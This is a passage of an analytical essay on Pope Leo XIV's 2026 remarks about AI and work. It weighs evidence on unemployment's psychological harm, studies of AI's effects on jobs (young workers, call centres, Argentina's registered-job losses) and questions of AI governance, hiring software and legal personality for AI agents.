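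The Irish philosopher John Danaher applies this to automation in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that paid work is structurally bad because employers have too much power over workers, the rewards are unfair, and work spreads into people's free time. A worker can't escape these problems by finding a better employer, because competition pushes most workplaces the same way. Danaher concludes that people should welcome machines that take their jobs, as long as they find another way to distribute income.

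Part of this dispute is about what "work" means. Danaher uses the word for activity that people do for an economic reward. John Paul II includes a parent's care for a child, so he would count much of what people might do in Danaher's future as work. The two also agree on many of the evils of actual jobs. Catholic teaching doesn't require a forty-hour week, and Russell's four-hour day would be compatible with it if the wages were enough to live on.

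Danaher is willing to imagine people without jobs finding fulfilment in games and virtual worlds. But Leo thinks people also need to do something for others, and that a society which keeps them comfortable and entertained could still leave them impoverished.

Weeks's objection is harder for the Church to answer. John Paul II wrote that the worker remains the purpose of work even when the work is monotonous or alienating. He meant this as a limit on how employers may treat people, but an employer could easily use it to tell a bored warehouse worker that the job already has dignity and needs no improvement. The Catholic reply is that hard work is a virtue only alongside a just organisation of work. That is a good reply to such an employer, but it doesn't address Weeks's complaint that work has too large a place in life.

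### What unemployment does besides cutting income

Another view is that jobs matter only for the money and, perhaps, the status. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), the economist William Stanley Jevons defined labour as painful exertion undergone for some later good. By that definition, nobody should miss a job if they can get the good without the exertion. Researchers have extensively studied this claim about how people fare.

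An early study took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village where most families lost their work when the textile mill closed. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel (1933) found that residents borrowed fewer library books afterwards, although they had far more time to read. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a structure for the day, contact outside the family, a shared purpose, a status and regular activity. Her list closely resembles Leo's. But it came from one village where people were also very poor, and poverty alone could explain much of their apathy.

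*Unemployment impairs mental health*, a 2009 paper by Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, against 16% of those with jobs. Some of this gap could exist because people with poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs. But the studies that followed people over time, and others of factory closures, indicated that unemployment also causes distress. The effect was larger in poorer and more unequal countries and where unemployment protection was weak, which is relevant to Argentina.

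Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann, in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), tried to separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of losing its wage. They used a German survey that interviewed the same working-age men every year, and compared each man's satisfaction with life when he had a job and when he didn't, adjusting for the change in income. The men were less satisfied when they were out of work, and the lost income explained only a small part of the difference. This is evidence that jobs matter for more than money, though a statistical adjustment is not the same as actually replacing someone's pay.

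Other German research gives some support to the critics of work. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Andreas Knabe and colleagues (2010) asked employed and unemployed people to reconstruct the previous day and report how they had felt. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse than employed people while doing similar things. But they spent more time on things they enjoyed, and over the whole day the two groups felt about equally good. Unemployment seems to hurt people's judgement of their lives more than their average mood, and that judgement is closer to what Leo calls existential dignity than to pleasure.

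The social status attached to being unemployed matters a lot to people's satisfaction with life. In *Changing Identity*, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) studied Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. These people had no job before or after retiring, yet their satisfaction with life rose substantially. The researchers attribute the rise to the fact that retired people no longer break the social rule that adults should have a job. If people needed work itself to feel satisfied with their lives, going from "unemployed" to "retired" should not have helped so much.

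Leo can accept this finding, because he counts society's respect for people as part of their dignity. But if much of the harm comes from contempt for people without jobs, a society could reduce it by changing its attitudes as well as by creating jobs. Leo hints at this in the encyclical when he writes that places losing work to technology must rethink how work is connected to citizenship, so that the unemployed can still take part in society.

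Unconditional money helps too. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept even if they found a job. In a survey near the end, they rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in a comparison group. Fewer than a third of the recipients answered, and an even smaller share of the comparison group, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to reply. The experiment also couldn't show what a job would have added to the recipients' satisfaction.

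People may need only a small amount of paid work. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde et al., 2019) analysed a British survey of more than 70,000 people. Those who moved from unemployment or from caring for children at home into jobs of eight hours a week or less had, on average, about a 30% lower risk of mental health problems. Longer hours brought no clear further benefit. The psychological case for having a job therefore doesn't extend to working full time, which gives Russell's view some support.

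The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees into three groups. One group got a paid job for about two months, another received the same amount in cash without working, and the third served as a comparison. The job improved people's psychological well-being substantially more than the cash did. When offered the chance, 66% of the workers were willing to continue without pay.

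Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the surveys, and the result is what we would expect if Leo's argument is right. The refugees were very poor and the money mattered a great deal to them, yet they still valued the work for its own sake. But Bangladesh bars them from most employment, and there is little else to do in a camp. The call-centre worker on a lifelong salary would live in a city and have decades to find another use for her time, so we can't infer from the trial how she would fare.

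## Whether AI is costing jobs, in Argentina and elsewhere

Leo's warning at UCA that AI and unregulated automation can put "so many jobs" at risk was partly about the future. In the four years since ChatGPT's release, researchers have looked for effects on employment in payroll records. They have found some among young people in office occupations, but very little in national totals. Argentina has lost many registered jobs over the same period, but the available explanations have little to do with AI.

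### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, so an occupation can be highly exposed before any employer has changed anything. Displacement happens when an employer uses AI for a worker's tasks and ends that person's job. Employers can also hire fewer people, which harms applicants while existing staff keep their jobs. Net job loss is a fall in total employment after counting any new jobs that AI helps create.

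Suppose that 100 people work in an occupation and AI removes 40% of the labour needed for each unit of output. Sixty people can now produce what 100 did before. For all 100 to keep their jobs, customers would have to buy 100/60 of the old amount, or about 67% more. In general, if AI saves a share *s* of the labour per unit, demand has to grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep employment level. The required growth rises much faster than the saving:

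| Labour saved per unit of output | Workers needed at constant output | Growth in demand needed to keep all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 25% |
| 40% | 60 | 67% |
| 60% | 40 | 150% |
| 80% | 20 | 400% |

If AI can help with tasks that fill 40% of the working week, and halves the time they take, exposure is 40% but the labour saved is 20%. Time that staff spend checking AI's output reduces the saving further.

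Whether demand grows enough depends largely on price. If wages are the employer's only cost and customers get the whole saving, the price falls by 40%. All 100 workers then keep their jobs if customers spend the same total amount as before, because that money now buys 67% more. Economists call this a price elasticity of 1. If wages are only half of the cost, the price falls by just 20%, and raising sales by 67% takes an elasticity of about 2.3, meaning customers must be more than twice as responsive to price. If the employer keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall, so customers have no new reason to buy more.

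An employer can also cut its workforce without dismissing anyone. If it starts with 100 workers, and 15% of the staff leave each year and aren't replaced, 61 remain after three years. People who would have applied for those vacancies lose out, but they don't appear in any count of dismissals.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm concerns these would-be applicants. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied monthly records of millions of workers, up to mid-2025, from ADP, the largest US payroll company. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by nearly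 20% from its peak.

The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, not in those where they use it as an assistant. The economists suggest that AI replaces the book knowledge of a recent graduate more easily than the practical knowledge of someone with fifteen years in the job.

Higher US interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic might also explain the decline. The three economists therefore compared workers within the same company in the same month, which removes the effect of shocks to the whole company. The result held, including when they excluded technology firms. This is a good control, but it doesn't remove a shock that hits junior staff in particular, such as a decision to stop training graduates when money is tight. The timing also fits the AI explanation a little awkwardly,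 since the decline began when few companies had reorganised any work around AI.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, uses résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an AI adopter once the firm has advertised for someone to integrate the technology into its business. Junior employment then fell at those firms relative to others, mostly because of slower hiring rather than dismissals, while senior employment kept rising. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may differ from other firms in many ways, so the study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall, but two quite different sources of data now point to the same group of workers.

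In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic measured workers' exposure to AI partly by what people use its Claude models for at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. The rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen about 14%, though the estimate was only just statistically significant.

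The American findings fit Leo's worry about insecure work among young people better than they fit the usual idea of machines replacing long-serving workers.

### Studies that find no aggregate effect

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, customer support staff, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of the workers' pay and hours. Chatbots were already common in these workplaces, but the economists found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

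Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily, so employment law probably doesn't explain why the effect was so small. The modest time saving is a better explanation because, by the formula above, demand needs to rise only about 3% to offset a 3% saving and leave employment unchanged. However, the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when workers were using chatbots far weaker than the AI agents of late 2026, which can carry out long tasks by themselves.

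*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale University, found no discernible disruption across the US labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It compared how quickly workers shifted between occupations in that period with how quickly they did so when personal computers and the internet arrived. The mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in those earlier periods, but the trend had started before ChatGPT.

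National employment figures can look flat even when one group is losing jobs. If young people in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of a workforce and their employment fell by 13%, total employment would fall by about a quarter of one per cent. Normal monthly statistical noise could hide that. The studies of young workers and of whole economies therefore don't contradict each other, and quoting only one kind is misleading.

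Employers report small effects so far but expect larger ones. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than 80% said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. That would be a real loss, but they were guessing, and most had used AI for only an hour or two a week.

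### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for net job loss, because the work is mostly conversation and AI systems can now hold one. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a call handled by a person costs $2 to $10 and expects AI to do it for pennies. It also argues that there is a fixed "lump of calls to answer". People phone their bank when a card stops working, and lower costs at the bank won't make that happen more often. If AI saved 80% of the labour, there would have to be five times as many calls to keep everyone in work, which is hard to imagine.

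For a long time employment in the industry rose instead. In the Philippines, one of its centres, employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Some economists explain this with an idea from William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. When efficiency makes something cheaper to use, people may use more of it in total.

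The Philippine figures may reflect jobs moving from the US, where large companies were cutting thousands of support jobs over the same period. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is easier to trade. Research on an early AI feature that translated eBay listings found a 17.5% rise in exports. If AI helps a company move its support desk from Ohio to Manila, employment in Manila grows even if the number of calls does not. Others interviewed by Fortune thought the industry would survive because of AI's weaknesses. The LessWrong essay likewise mentions companies that dismissed their call-centre staff and rehired them soon afterwards.

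More recent data suggest that the growth has ended. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Because the figure covers the whole occupation worldwide, moving jobs between countries can't explain the decline.

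The Philippines has not yet followed. The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) that firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, by the industry association's count. That is about 3% growth on a workforce of nearly two million, whereas doubling in nine years takes about 8% a year. If the two figures cover the same firms, growth has slowed a lot.

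A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is much smaller than the collapse many people predicted. Call centres lose a large share of their staff every year, so employers could have made a cut of this size just by hiring slightly fewer people. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because customers have also moved to apps and websites where they can solve problems themselves. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence of net job losses across an entire occupation whose work AI can do.

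Revelio Labs also found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who left their jobs found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These jobs are also highly exposed to AI, so some of these workers may have to change jobs again.

### Exposure in Latin America

Researchers have estimated how exposed Latin American jobs are to AI, but there is much less evidence on what employers there have done. *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), by Paweł Gmyrek and colleagues, estimates that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and that 3.3% are in the most exposed group. The estimates are based on thousands of tasks that researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, scored using worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models. The share with some exposure is 34%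 in rich countries and 11% in poor ones. Women are about twice as likely as men to be in the most exposed group, largely because so many of them do clerical work.

*Buffer or Bottleneck?* (2024), an earlier ILO and World Bank study by Gmyrek, Hernán Winkler and Santiago Garganta, estimated that 26% to 38% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean are exposed to generative AI in some way. It classed 2% to 5% of jobs as at risk of full automation. In another 8% to 14%, AI could make workers more productive, but nearly half of the people in those jobs lack the digital tools to benefit.

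The projection of 1.8 million unemployed at a rate of 7.9% implies that about 21 million people in Argentina have work. At the regional rates, 5.5 to 8 million of them would be in exposed jobs and roughly 400,000 to one million in jobs at risk of full automation. Argentina is more urban and better educated than much of the region, so its true exposure may be towards the upper end. On these numbers, "so many jobs" is a fair description of what is at risk, though not a forecast of job losses.

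Informal work lowers these estimates. Street vendors, bricklayers and waste pickers do physical work that a language model can't, and the exposed jobs in the region are mostly urban, formal and better paid. Because 45% of Argentine workers have informal jobs, a large part of the workforce is fairly safe from direct replacement by chatbots. Low wages also protect some exposed workers for a while, because employers save less by replacing them.

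But informal workers can lose income because of automation that doesn't affect their own tasks. If an insurance office in Rosario uses AI instead of hiring assistants, some of the people it would have employed will drive for a ride-hailing app or sell clothes from home. The added competition lowers the earnings of people already doing that work. An exposure index still rates the driver's job as safe, although AI has indirectly reduced the driver's income.

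Informal workers also have no severance pay or unemployment insurance, which give a registered bank clerk who loses her job to software some money and some time to look for another. A bookkeeper who does the accounts of small shops for cash gets neither when the shops switch to an app.

### The figure of 465,811 lost jobs

Correo reported that 465,811 registered private-sector jobs were lost under Milei, but that figure, which it took from the think tank CEPA, appears to include public employees too.

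CEPA uses records from the agency that supervises workplace accident insurance. Employers must insure their registered staff, so the records give a monthly count of formal jobs. Diario Panorama's *Santiago del Estero perdió más de 12.000 empleos registrados* explains that the count covers only workers with this insurance, not everyone who has a job. It includes the public sector. Diario Junio's *Los 1.000 días de Milei* (2026) reports that public administration accounts for 72,312 of the jobs lost in the period up to May 2026.

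CEPA counts from November 2023, the month before Milei took office. Its total was 411,613 in May 2026 and 467,989 in August, according to El Diario Paraná's *Entre Ríos incluida* (2026). The August data came out a few days after the pope's speech, so 465,811 is most likely the total for July.

The Secretaría de Trabajo's *Panorama mensual del trabajo registrado* (2025) describes a separate series for private employees, which the labour ministry takes from pension records. By that measure, 274,339 jobs were lost up to August, according to La Capital's *Se perdieron más de 7.500 puestos de trabajo formales* (2026). Two earlier figures come from CEPA's *Mercado de Trabajo Cuarto Trimestre 2025* (2026) and La Arena's *Desde que asumió Milei se perdieron más de 241 mil empleos privados* (2026). The December total for all registered jobs comes from CEPA's *Análisis de la dinámica laboral y de empleadores*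 (2026).

| Loss since November 2023, up to | All registered jobs, from insurance records | Private employees only, from pension records |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 297,716 | 200,941 |
| May 2026 | 411,613 | 241,200 |
| August 2026 | 467,989 | 274,339 |

Calling the larger number "private" therefore overstates the private loss by about 70%. Public administration explains only part of the gap between the columns. The rest probably comes from public employees listed under other activities in the insurance records, such as education, and from differences between the two sets of records. The loss is serious and still growing on either measure. It amounts to 4.7% of all registered jobs and 4.3% of private ones.

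Some of these people kept working but became self-employed. Argentina lost 200,941 registered private jobs between November 2023 and December 2025, while the number of people in the *monotributo*, a simplified tax scheme for the self-employed, rose by 159,501. CEPA concludes that unprotected work is partly replacing good jobs. The totals don't show whether the same people moved from registered jobs to the *monotributo*, but many probably did. For example, a graphic designer whose agency dismisses her and then hires her as a freelancer would count in both totals.

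### What caused the Argentine losses

These records don't include the reasons jobs disappeared, but the industries that lost the most offer a clue. Up to May 2026, manufacturing lost 97,312 registered jobs, construction 80,399 and transport and storage 72,480, Diario Junio reports. Together with public administration, they account for 78% of the total. Construction lost 16.8% of its jobs, probably not because of generative AI, which doesn't do manual building work. A more likely cause is that Milei halted most public works soon after taking office.

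Public administration is different, because it employs many clerks whose tasks AI could do. In the city of Buenos Aires, it lost more registered jobs than any other activity, according to CEPA's *Análisis de la dinámica laboral y de empleadores en la Ciudad* (2026). But *Empleo en el sector público* (2025), a report by the government's Unidad de Evaluación de Impacto, says the government eliminated 59,924 posts, or 11.9% of staff, by October 2025 to reduce spending and remove inefficiency. The government may later use AI to do some of the work with fewer people.

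Perfil's *Los cierres avanzan* (2026) gives competing explanations for private-sector closures. The government says inefficient firms closed because they couldn't adapt, while critics blame weak consumption and the economic programme. The newspaper emphasises the combination of cheaper imports and rising utility bills. About 32,400 employers disappeared from the records between November 2023 and August 2026. Closures on this scale suggest firms that couldn't sell enough or pay their bills, since a business that automates successfully usually survives with fewer staff. CEPA points to subsidy cuts, looser labour rules, lower investment and moves into informal work, and does not include AI among the causes it gives there.

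The geography of the job losses also fits the economic explanation. The province of Buenos Aires, which has much of the country's industry, lost 60,579 registered private-sector jobs in the year to August 2026, according to La Capital. Neuquén, the Patagonian province where oil and gas production is booming at the Vaca Muerta shale field, gained 9,057.

La Arena notes that the fall in private registered employment under Milei is very similar to the one in the crisis that ended Mauricio Macri's presidency in 2019. A recession and a currency crisis caused that earlier fall, before ChatGPT existed.

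One weakness of this evidence is that it sorts jobs by industry, not occupation. If a supermarket chain replaces its invoice clerks with software, the loss appears under commerce, just as it would for cashiers. In August 2026, commerce, manufacturing and transport together lost about 8,200 private jobs, and all other shrinking industries lost fewer than 1,800. Some of those 8,200 could have been office jobs that employers automated. Some Argentines may therefore have already lost their jobs to AI, but nothing links it to more than a small part of CEPA's total of 465,811, so that figure doesn't prove Leo's warning about AI.

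Leo's remarks on the harm of unemployment apply whatever the cause, but the right response depends on the cause. Regulating AI would not have saved the job of a welder whose factory lost its customers to imports.

### How far the data can guide expectations

Most of the evidence predates current AI systems. The Danish surveys ended in 2024 and the first payroll results in mid-2025, when AI systems still needed a person to direct them at almost every step. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A study that found no effect from chatbots in 2024 is good evidence for that year, but only weak evidence of how agents will affect the same occupations in 2028.

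Stable employment so far can be misleading, because employment could stay level through AI's early improvements and then fall fast, without any change in how employers behave. In the example of the 100 workers, if AI saves 3% of labour, ordinary growth in demand makes up for it within a year or two. If it saves 20%, demand has to rise by a quarter to keep all 100 employed, which a growing industry might manage over several years. If it saves 60%, demand has to rise by 150%, and very few occupations have ever had such growth quickly.

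Change could also come more slowly, because companies have to redesign their work, connect AI to old records and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and many customers still want to talk to a person. The call-centre figures show how slow adoption can be even where the work is well suited to AI. New occupations will also appear, which exposure indexes cannot count in advance.

The evidence so far supports Leo's cautious wording that AI "can" put many jobs at risk. AI has probably begun to make it harder for young people to enter some occupations, but the evidence does not show that it has caused mass unemployment in Argentina or anywhere else. Still, a government that waits for proof in the unemployment figures could act too late, especially in a country where people who lose formal jobs can rarely afford to stay unemployed.

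An earlier sign of AI costing jobs in Argentina would be a fall in registered hiring of people under 25 in banking, software, accounting and customer service while the rest of the economy was growing. Data broken down only by industry can't show this, and the August figures weren't published until mid-November. With better records by age and occupation, officials could distinguish clerks' jobs lost to software from welders' jobs lost to imports.

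## Who should decide how AI is used

Even if better records could show a government which jobs are going to software, somebody would still have to decide how employers may use it. Leo claims that technology must be subject to ethics, though at UCA he said so in one sentence and did not argue for it. He is also associated with the claim that the people who build AI or profit from it should not make these decisions alone. The reasons for both claims are in his encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and in his statements and posts from June to October 2026.

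### Subjecting technology to ethics

Argentine newspapers reported Leo's sentence about ethics slightly differently. According to Perfil's *El Papa León XIV le puso un límite al algoritmo* (2026), he said that technology itself has to be subject to ethics. Lejtman wrote that Leo wanted criteria of responsibility and ethics for the *use* of AI. If ethics applies only to use, then only the employer who installs a program for ranking staff is responsible for it, not the engineers who wrote it.

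*The Pope Says It's Impossible to Call AI 'Morally Neutral'* (Welch, 2026) reports that Leo had already rejected that view on X on 25 June. In his post, which repeats a passage of the encyclical, he wrote that every technical tool embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise, and how to classify people. It is therefore not enough to ask whether someone uses a system for good or bad purposes. He wanted the companies that develop AI to take responsibility at every stage.

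The program that ranks staff by their absences puts carers near the bottom of the list even when the employer means well. Someone who thinks technology is neutral could rightly reply that the fault lies with whoever chose the criteria, and that a kinder employer could use the same data to find staff who need help. But anyone who blames the criteria accepts most of Leo's point, because somebody chose them before any employer used the program.

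Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests and to prefer some kinds of answer, so even chatbots are not fully neutral, though they can either draft a dismissal letter or help a worker contest one. Anthropic, for example, has subjected its Claude models to ethics that it chose itself, and it publishes a document, which it calls a constitution, describing the values it wants them to have.

Almost everyone agrees that technology should be subject to ethics, but people disagree about whose. Leo XIV (2026), in *Ai Partecipanti al Meeting dell'International Catholic Legislators Network*, told Catholic politicians in August that open debate should settle the ethical code for AI, under shared criteria of social justice, and that no single ideology or interest should dictate the values in these systems. An atheist might ask whether Catholic doctrine is one of those ideologies. If Leo applies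 his rule consistently, the Church can take part in the debate but can't veto the outcome. The rule also works better for some questions than for others. Few people would defend software that rejects women for being women, but there is no shared view of what a profitable company owes to staff it no longer needs.

### Software that hires, dismisses and schedules

Leo's remark about discernment, as La Nación quotes it, can be read as a claim about what software can do or as a prohibition. These readings have different implications for ordinary decisions about staff.

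Evidence from hiring counts against the remark as a claim about ability. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm turned the answers into a rating, which managers could overrule. New staff stayed about 15% longer once a firm had the test, and managers who overruled the rating more often hired staff who left sooner. If those managers had known something useful about the applicants that the test missed, overruling it should have improved the results.

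But a forecast of how long someone will stay isn't the moral judgement Leo means by discernment. Somebody first had to decide that staying a long time makes a good employee. Forecasts can also repeat past injustices. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The program had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men.

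The claim that software can't reason about a particular case has also become harder to defend. A current AI system, told about an employee who missed work to nurse her father, can list the considerations for and against dismissing her, and may do so better than a tired manager. In a passage of the encyclical that he repeated in October, Leo answers that AI systems have no experiences and do not know from the inside what love, work or responsibility mean. On this view, a program's advice could match a wise person's word for word and still not be discernment, because nobody has taken responsibility for it. That position is coherent, but it no longer implies that software will make worse decisions, and much of the support for it comes from the belief that a person *ought* to be responsible.

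So the remark is more useful as a prohibition, but how strict it should be depends on the decision. An employer with 3,000 applicants would need 250 hours to give each application five minutes. If the law required a person to weigh every one, most would get only a glance. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested another division of labour on 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed all the interviews and decided whom to hire. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after a month. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI. This arrangement respects the prohibition because people made the decisions, but it removes the human presence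 that Leo also values.

The prohibition is easier to defend for dismissals. Even a large employer dismisses few people compared with the number of applicants it rejects, the harm to each is greater, and the facts that matter are often not in any database. European data protection law already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to seriously harmful decisions made by software alone. Several drivers relied on this right when they sued Uber for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic.

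That case shows how easily an employer can satisfy, on paper, a rule about human judgement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require a person to supervise software and concluded that people are mostly unable to supervise it as required. They often follow a program's bad advice and overrule its good advice. Green also worries that a nominal supervisor makes a faulty system look acceptable.

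Rostering is different again, because a supermarket with 80 full-time staff has to fill about 400 shifts a week and nobody needs to weigh the ethics of each one. A program may be fairer than a manager who gives friends the Sundays off. The harm comes from what the program optimises. If it matches staffing to the latest forecast of customer numbers, workers learn their hours a day or two ahead and can't arrange childcare.

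Since 2017 Seattle has required large retail and restaurant chains to post schedules 14 days in advance and to pay extra for late changes. Kristen Harknett, Daniel Schneider and Véronique Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, found that workers' hours became more predictable, they slept better, and they had less trouble paying for basics. The city did not have to put a person in charge of each shift or inspect any software code. In rostering, people need to use discernment mainly when they write the rules and decide on exceptions, such as when a man needs every Tuesday off for dialysis.

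### Babel, Jerusalem and the governance of AI

The encyclical's two biblical images are partly about who decides. In Leo's retelling of Babel, the builders share a single language, technology and direction. They want to make a name for themselves, and they sacrifice human dignity to efficiency. Their project ends in confusion because it leaves no room for difference. Leo doesn't say that building a tower is wrong in itself.

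Leo's alternative is the example of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court who returned to Jerusalem when its walls were in ruins. Nehemiah first inspected the damage in silence, then called the families together, gave each a section of wall to rebuild, listened to their worries and dealt with opposition. *Magnifica Humanitas* stresses that he "did not impose solutions from above". This is close to subsidiarity, and it is an argument against letting either a government ministry or a company plan every use of AI.

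The comparison has limits. Jerusalem's families agreed that they wanted a wall, but people disagree about whether some AI systems should exist at all. In the biblical account, many families also repaired the stretch nearest their own house, which they could see and understand. Nurses can say a great deal about how a hospital should use software that sorts patients by urgency, but they can't inspect how its developer trained it. Nehemiah was also less gentle than the summary suggests. He had the king's permission and later made rich creditors return land they had taken from the poor, and Leo's model needs someone with similar authority.

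In a part of the encyclical on responsibility, transparency and governance, Leo asks for adequate laws, independent oversight, education for users and a politics that doesn't abdicate its task. He told the Catholic politicians that their job was to guide innovation wisely, not to prevent it. He said good legislation encourages scientific creativity while protecting users from exploitation, guarding their privacy and ensuring transparency about new technologies.

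Leo does not say which kind of transparency he wants. An employer might have to tell a rejected job applicant that software screened her application, which criteria it applied, or why it rejected her. The last is the hardest, because even developers often can't say exactly why a large AI model gave one answer and not another. An overseer could instead test the software, for instance by submitting thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the results.

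### Private power and weak states

The claim that AI's builders shouldn't decide alone rests on how much power they hold. *Magnifica Humanitas* says that states used to guide innovation, but that private, often transnational companies now drive it and have more resources than many governments. A few people compete over the future of technology, others study it, and most look on and hope for the best. Leo thinks regulation is necessary but not enough, because people also have to ask who holds this power and how they use it.

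On 28 August, Leo XIV (2026) returned to the subject in *Membri dell'Institut International des Sciences Administratives*, telling specialists in public administration that AI tools were unfortunately in the hands of large economic and technological players. The English version in MercoPress' *The Pope says states struggle to control the concentration of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes these as tools "which the state finds it hard to control". He wondered whether people would be able to control the machines themselves in future, and said that private interests must not override the good of the human family.

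The market argument against Leo's claim, that companies have to please their customers, is a good one when the person affected is the customer. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another. But a job applicant doesn't choose or pay for the software that screens her, and may never find out that it exists. The developer's customer is the employer, who may be satisfied with a program that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten, as long as enough good ones get through. Leo's claim is strongest where the people harmed by a decision have no way to punish the people who make it.

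Leo objects to private interests having the last word, which leaves room for builders to have a say. They know more than anyone else about what their systems do, and a regulator who ignored them would make worse rules.

Not every state has the power to control AI companies. The United States has real power over those on its territory, while a small country that rents its AI from abroad has very little. Leo told the politicians in August that poorer nations risk becoming ever more dependent on richer ones, and warned of economic "colonialism". But a government with no influence over a foreign developer can still regulate employers within its borders, as Seattle did. That may be enough for decisions about staff, but it would not be enough for a danger built into the AI model itself.

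### Legal personality for AI agents

On 30 October Leo spoke to AI experts at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body on life and ethics. Perfil's *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA* (2026) led with his opposition to giving AI agents rights or legal personality. A legal person can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name.

Leo said that machines are tools, not persons. He also argued in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026) that giving them legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity.

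Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. When he asked for the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and made the airline pay. The sum was a few hundred dollars, but an employer could try the same defence if an AI agent wrongly dismissed someone.

Legal personality has serious defenders. Companies are legal persons, although nobody thinks a company feels joy or pain. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that someone harmed by a robot could claim damages even if no human was clearly at fault. If the law also made each agent carry insurance, a victim might get paid sooner than by suing three companies that blame each other. Leo's worry still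 applies, because the companies would have less reason to prevent the harm. A law could avoid this by requiring the insurance and keeping the companies liable, but then making the agent a legal person would add little.

This argument doesn't depend on Leo's statement that AI has no experiences, which is more open to dispute. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argued that some AI systems might realistically become conscious in the near future. If they did, the case for giving them some protection would be much stronger, but employers would still be responsible for what they told those systems to do.

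Perfil reported Leo as saying that responsibility must rest with an AI agent's human creators, but the Vatican's text is broader and mentions only human responsibility. If an employer tells a recruiting agent to reject anyone with a gap in their CV, most people would blame the employer before the developer. If the agent invents a criminal record for an applicant, the developer looks more at fault. Leo doesn't say how to divide responsibility between employers and developers.

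He also said in October that people must never delegate decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force to machines, and that these decisions must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. Decisions about jobs aren't on this list, so his remark at UCA goes further. The same three adjectives would still make a good test for dismissals, one the Uber reviews would probably have failed. The manager would need the power to overturn the program's recommendation, and would have to hear the worker's side before deciding and answer for the decision afterwards.

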